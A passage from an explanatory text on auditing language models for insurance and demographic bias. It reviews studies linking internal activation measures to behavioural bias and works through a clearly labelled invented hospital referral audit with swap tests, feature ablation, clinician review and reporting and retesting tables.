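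Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared an internal and a behavioural measure in three models that answered career questions. For the internal measure, they built a direction from sentences by self-described experts and novices, then calculated how far each user's prompt lay along it. The behavioural measure was the reading level of the answers. Race and gender shifted the internal score but mostly left the reading level unchanged, while stated income, which is closely related to insurance status, affected both. Reading level is a narrow measure, though, because a model could give one group worse advice in equally complex sentences.

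The largest gap between association and action appears in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which used surnames instead of activations. The study asked eight models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for Chilean surnames. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. But when the models assessed otherwise identical candidates, the surnames made almost no difference, and five models met a preset standard for equivalence. The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With only eight models and hardly any decision effects to predict, the study could have missed a real relationship.

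Earlier studies also disagree about how closely internal bias is linked to behavioural bias. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak links in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger links in studies of prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to researchers using different metrics for internal and behavioural bias. None of these comparisons establishes that an internal score can replace a test of clinical decisions.

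### An invented audit of a referral assistant

The hospital, model and figures in this example are invented. A hospital plans to use an open-weight model that reads primary care notes and recommends an urgent or routine cardiology appointment. Its clinicians decide in advance that insurance must not affect urgency and that a difference of more than three percentage points would matter.

The auditor takes 400 notes about patients under 65 and makes two versions of each, one with "Insurance: private" and one with "Insurance: Medicaid". The auditor runs the model ten times on each version, using the hospital's settings, and also runs it on the original notes of 600 Medicaid patients and 600 privately insured patients. Finally, the auditor finds an internal feature that activates on mentions of Medicaid and sets it to zero.

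| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Insurance swap | Urgent for 62.0% with private insurance and 55.5% with Medicaid, a difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.0) |
| Repeat runs | Instability floor of 18.0% with private insurance and 18.6% with Medicaid |
| Flip rate between versions | 19.1% |
| Pharmacy name swapped as a control | Difference of 0.3 points (−1.0 to 1.6) |
| Real patients | Urgent for 34% of each group |
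| Insurance feature set to zero | Swap difference falls to 2.1 points |
| Equally active, unrelated feature set to zero | Swap difference of 6.3 points |

The flip rate is only 0.8 points above the average floor, as the squared-effect formula predicts, but the signed difference is clear. The feature intervention supports the swap result and suggests that this feature accounts for about two thirds of the effect. The group comparison seems to contradict both, because the model refers Medicaid patients just as often.

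The label may have less influence in the original notes, or the Medicaid patients may be sicker, so that equal referral rates leave more of them without the appointment they need. To find out, two cardiologists review all 1,200 notes with the insurance status removed and decide which patients needed an urgent appointment.

| | Medicaid | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Needed an urgent appointment | 240 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
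| Of these, the model recommended one | 168 (70%) | 153 (85%) |
| Did not need one, but the model recommended it | 36 | 51 |
| All urgent recommendations | 204 (34%) | 204 (34%) |

More Medicaid patients than privately insured patients needed urgent care, but the model missed a greater share of them (72, compared with 27 privately insured patients). These differences cancelled out in the totals, which explains why the results conflicted.

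The auditor then deletes the insurance line from the real notes and runs the model again. The model now catches 187 of the 240 Medicaid patients, or 78 percent, and still catches 85 percent of the others. The remaining gap of seven points, with an interval from −0.3 to 14.5, could be due to chance or to proxies for insurance status.

Many of the passages that activate the insurance feature mention missed appointments, which may be a proxy for insurance status. In a new test, changing "kept two appointments" to "missed two appointments" lowers urgent referrals by 12 percentage points. Among patients who needed urgent care, missed appointments appear in 25 percent of Medicaid notes and 10 percent of other notes. Multiplying this 15-point difference by the 12-point effect gives 1.8 points, about a quarter of the remaining gap.

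The hospital removes the insurance line permanently. It doesn't use the feature intervention as a remedy, because the intervention left part of the effect in place and deleting the line is simpler. It also postpones deployment, since the remaining gap could still be far above three points. Narrowing the interval to about four points either way would require roughly 4,100 reviewed notes.

### What the audit report should record

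Another auditor should be able to repeat the tests from the report and see which claims they support. For the invented hospital, the entries would include:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and margin | Insurance must not change urgency; differences above three points matter; date of the decision |
| System | Exact model version, numerical precision, serving software, full prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and any other models in the team |
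| Cases | Source of the 400 notes, how the auditor chose them, and the exact insurance and control lines |
| Swap | Rates for both versions, signed difference with its interval, floor for each version, refusals and run times |
| Groups | Number of patients who needed care, numbers caught and missed, who judged need, and any missing records |
| Internal test | Layer, feature, passages that activate it, size of the change and control feature |
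| Conflicts | Equal referral rates despite the swap effect, and the review that explained them |
| Open questions | The remaining seven-point gap, patients over 65 and other kinds of insurance |

The report should give each decision its own row, because combining stable and unstable decisions can hide an effect. It should list every comparison the auditor made, including those that showed no effect. If the hospital needs the audit for legal purposes, the report should state which legal claim each result is relevant to.

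### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Reason to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version or further training | The weights change, so both the answers and the internal features may change |
| Prompt | New instructions can make a model act on an association it previously ignored |
| Numerical precision or serving software | Two copies of one model can make very different decisions |
| Reasoning setting | Working step by step can change both the decisions and their stability |
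| Team structure | Other agents can widen, shrink or spread a difference |

After any of these changes, the auditor should run a new swap test with new repeat runs, because the old floor may no longer apply. The auditor should also run the changed system on the stored patient notes. The cardiologists' judgements remain usable, so this second comparison takes much less work. If the weights have changed, the auditor has to find and check the internal features again. Changing only the prompt leaves those features in place, but their effect on the answer may differ.

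A new version of the software that prepares the notes also matters because it might restore the insurance line. The hospital needs a new group comparison if it starts serving a different population, even if the model stays the same.

A provider can update a hosted model without notice. A hospital using one can therefore rerun a small, fixed set of cases every week and repeat the full audit if the decisions change more than expected from the earlier repeat runs.
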